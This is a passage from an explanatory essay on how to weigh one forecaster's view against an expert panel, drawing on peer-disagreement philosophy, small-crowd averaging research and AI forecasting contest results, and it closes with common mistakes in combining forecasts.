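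David Christensen, who also argues for moving toward the views of equally informed peers, gives an example that seems to count against doing so. Two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280. The friend who got $28 can surely be confident of being right. Elga replies that this friend would have said beforehand that if the other's answer looked absurd, the other had probably made the mistake. Lena can't dismiss the panel's forecast this way, because 5% isn't absurd, and the panel can't dismiss hers, since about one panelist in seven gave 50% or more.

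Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view. If two peers study the same evidence and one gives a hypothesis 80% and the other 20%, then under this view both should move to 50%, even if the evidence supports 20% and only one of them read it correctly. Kelly accepts that the peer who read the evidence correctly may have to move a little, but not that both should move equally far.

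In another of Kelly's examples, two peers give 70% and 90% when the evidence supports only 30%. They split the difference at 80%, which is now reasonable for them to believe under the equal weight view. This is a serious problem for panels, because agreement among people who made the same mistake would justify it. Kelly instead proposes basing belief on the total evidence, which includes both the original material and the fact that other competent people read it differently.

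Both positions are harder to apply when it is unclear whether the two sides are peers, as with Lena and the panel. Elga discusses a similar case, in which two friends, Ann and Beth, disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most related questions, such as whether people have souls, so even before considering abortion, Ann expects Beth to be wrong about it. Ann therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to meet Beth halfway.

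Lena could say the same about panelists who, in her view, have misjudged AI research for years, and they could say it about her, for example because they think she has always exaggerated AI's effect on the economy. Both sides would then keep their forecasts while following Elga's rule. The rule is more useful when they can compare their records on settled questions, because they can see who scored better without accepting each other's theories.

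Kelly's position allows Lena to stay near 50% if the evidence supports it. But she has to rely on her own reading to decide that it does, and a panelist who has misread the evidence will feel just as sure. METR's redactions make this harder, because neither side has seen all the evidence about how fast AI is speeding up its own development. Kelly is probably right about what makes a forecast reasonable, but Lena can't tell from that whether she is the one who made the mistake. The debate is still open. *More hope for conciliationism* describes the underlying puzzle, which is that we seem to ignore part of our evidence whether we change our view or keep it.

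The number of people who disagree with you also matters. Elga accepts that if 99 peers have independently reached a different answer from yours, their view should far outweigh your own. By that reasoning, Lena's forecast would get a weight of about 1 in 340 against a panel of LEAP's size. But panelists who read the same reports and repeat each other's arguments haven't judged the question independently, so the panel should count as far fewer than 339 separate opinions.

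People usually adjust their estimates too little. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) summarizes experiments in which people typically moved about 30% of the way toward another person's estimate, when going halfway would have been more accurate. If Lena did the same with the panel's corrected figure, she would end at 38% instead of 30%. People often wrongly believe they know more than their advisor, and Lena may too.

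### Small selected groups

Mannes and colleagues recommend ranking people by their past accuracy and averaging the forecasts of the best three to six, rather than relying on one person or the whole panel. They give the example of the economist Sung Won Sohn, who was reported in January 2006 to have been the most accurate of about 50 forecasters over the previous six months. Over the next six months, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation, so relying on Sohn alone would have been a mistake.

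The researchers tested three strategies on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory experiments and 28,000 forecasts of the US economy between 1969 and 2009. The first used the estimate of the person with the best record so far, the second averaged everyone's estimates, and the third averaged the estimates of a small group with the best records. The small group was almost always more accurate than the person with the best record, and did at least as well as the whole crowd. The published version, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), extends the analysis to 90 data sets and favors groups of about five.

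Small groups work because they leave out the weakest forecasters while keeping most of the benefit of averaging. Many people don't realize that averaging has a benefit. Mannes and colleagues asked 96 adults about a committee of five whose forecasts of attendance at a film series were wrong by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Sixty-seven thought the average of the five forecasts would be wrong by 30, which would be true only if all five always erred in the same direction. If one forecast is 20 too high and another is 20 too low, their average is exactly right.

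Choosing a good small group of forecasters requires past results that reflect skill. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri point out in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* that crowds are hard to beat where chance plays a large part, as in picking stocks, but that a smart subgroup could do better where some members are clearly more skilled.

A recent contest between AI forecasting programs (bots) and people shows how much selecting forecasters can matter. In the summer 2026 round of Metaculus's FutureEval series, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against a team of ten professional forecasters, where zero would be a tie. All 274 bots together scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals' probability. On a typical yes-or-no question, these scores mean that all the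 bots together gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals did, while the ten best gave it one about 0.3% lower. The ten best bots' deficit was far too small to be statistically significant.

The previous round, in spring, had a similar pattern. The best single bot scored −4.51, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and much larger teams did clearly worse. Metaculus had chosen the top ten by their scores on other questions, so they weren't picked for being lucky in this comparison. But anyone could enter a bot, and many were weak. A panel of invited experts probably has fewer poor forecasters to remove, so selection should help it less.

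These results may not carry over to forecasts of distant technology. The spring questions all settled within months, and a typical one asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus could therefore rank the bots on about 200 results, while forecasts of AI in 2050 have no results yet. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the related criticism that some questions in a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute could be answered from sports databases and climate records. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by people, but the criticism is fair. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI forecasters at least as good as the best people on traditional questions, and says that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds.

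Lena's deadline is only 13 months away, so the time horizon is less of a problem than it would be for a 2050 forecast. The larger problem is that AI has never outperformed experts at nearly all work, so there is no past frequency to look up.

A small group can still provide a useful check on the 30%. Suppose Lena and the four panelists with the best records on AI questions now give 50%, 40%, 25%, 12% and 8%. Their average is 27%, which supports the combined forecast. If the other four had all given less than 10%, we should have asked why the panel's best forecasters disagreed with her.

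### Common mistakes

Counting the same evidence twice usually makes the combined forecast too extreme. If two forecasters cite the same sources and the combined forecast is higher or lower than both of theirs, we may have made this mistake. Suppose we gave Lena's milestone a 2% chance before considering any evidence, then treated her 50% and the panel's corrected 10% as independent findings. Multiplying their odds and dividing by the starting odds would give 84%, which is far too high because both forecasts already reflect the same news about AI research. We would make a subtler version of the mistake if we raised the panel's figure to account for METR's report and then also gave Lena extra weight for having read it.

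Choosing an individual after the outcome is known makes that person's record look too good. This has probably happened if the record starts with the success that made the person famous. Leaving out that success and scoring only the later forecasts corrects the problem. If Lena had become known for the question on which she gave 60% and the panel 40%, only the other question should count. The ratio in her favor would then fall from 2.1 to 1.4, her weight would fall to about 41%, and the combined forecast would fall from 30% to about 26%.

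Treating a panel's wide probability curve as knowledge makes its early and late probabilities seem better supported than they are. One sign of this problem is that few panelists hold a view close to the panel's figure. For example, if 90 panelists give 1% and ten give 41%, the average is 5%, which no panelist believes. We would learn more by finding out why the two groups disagree and judging which has the better reasons.
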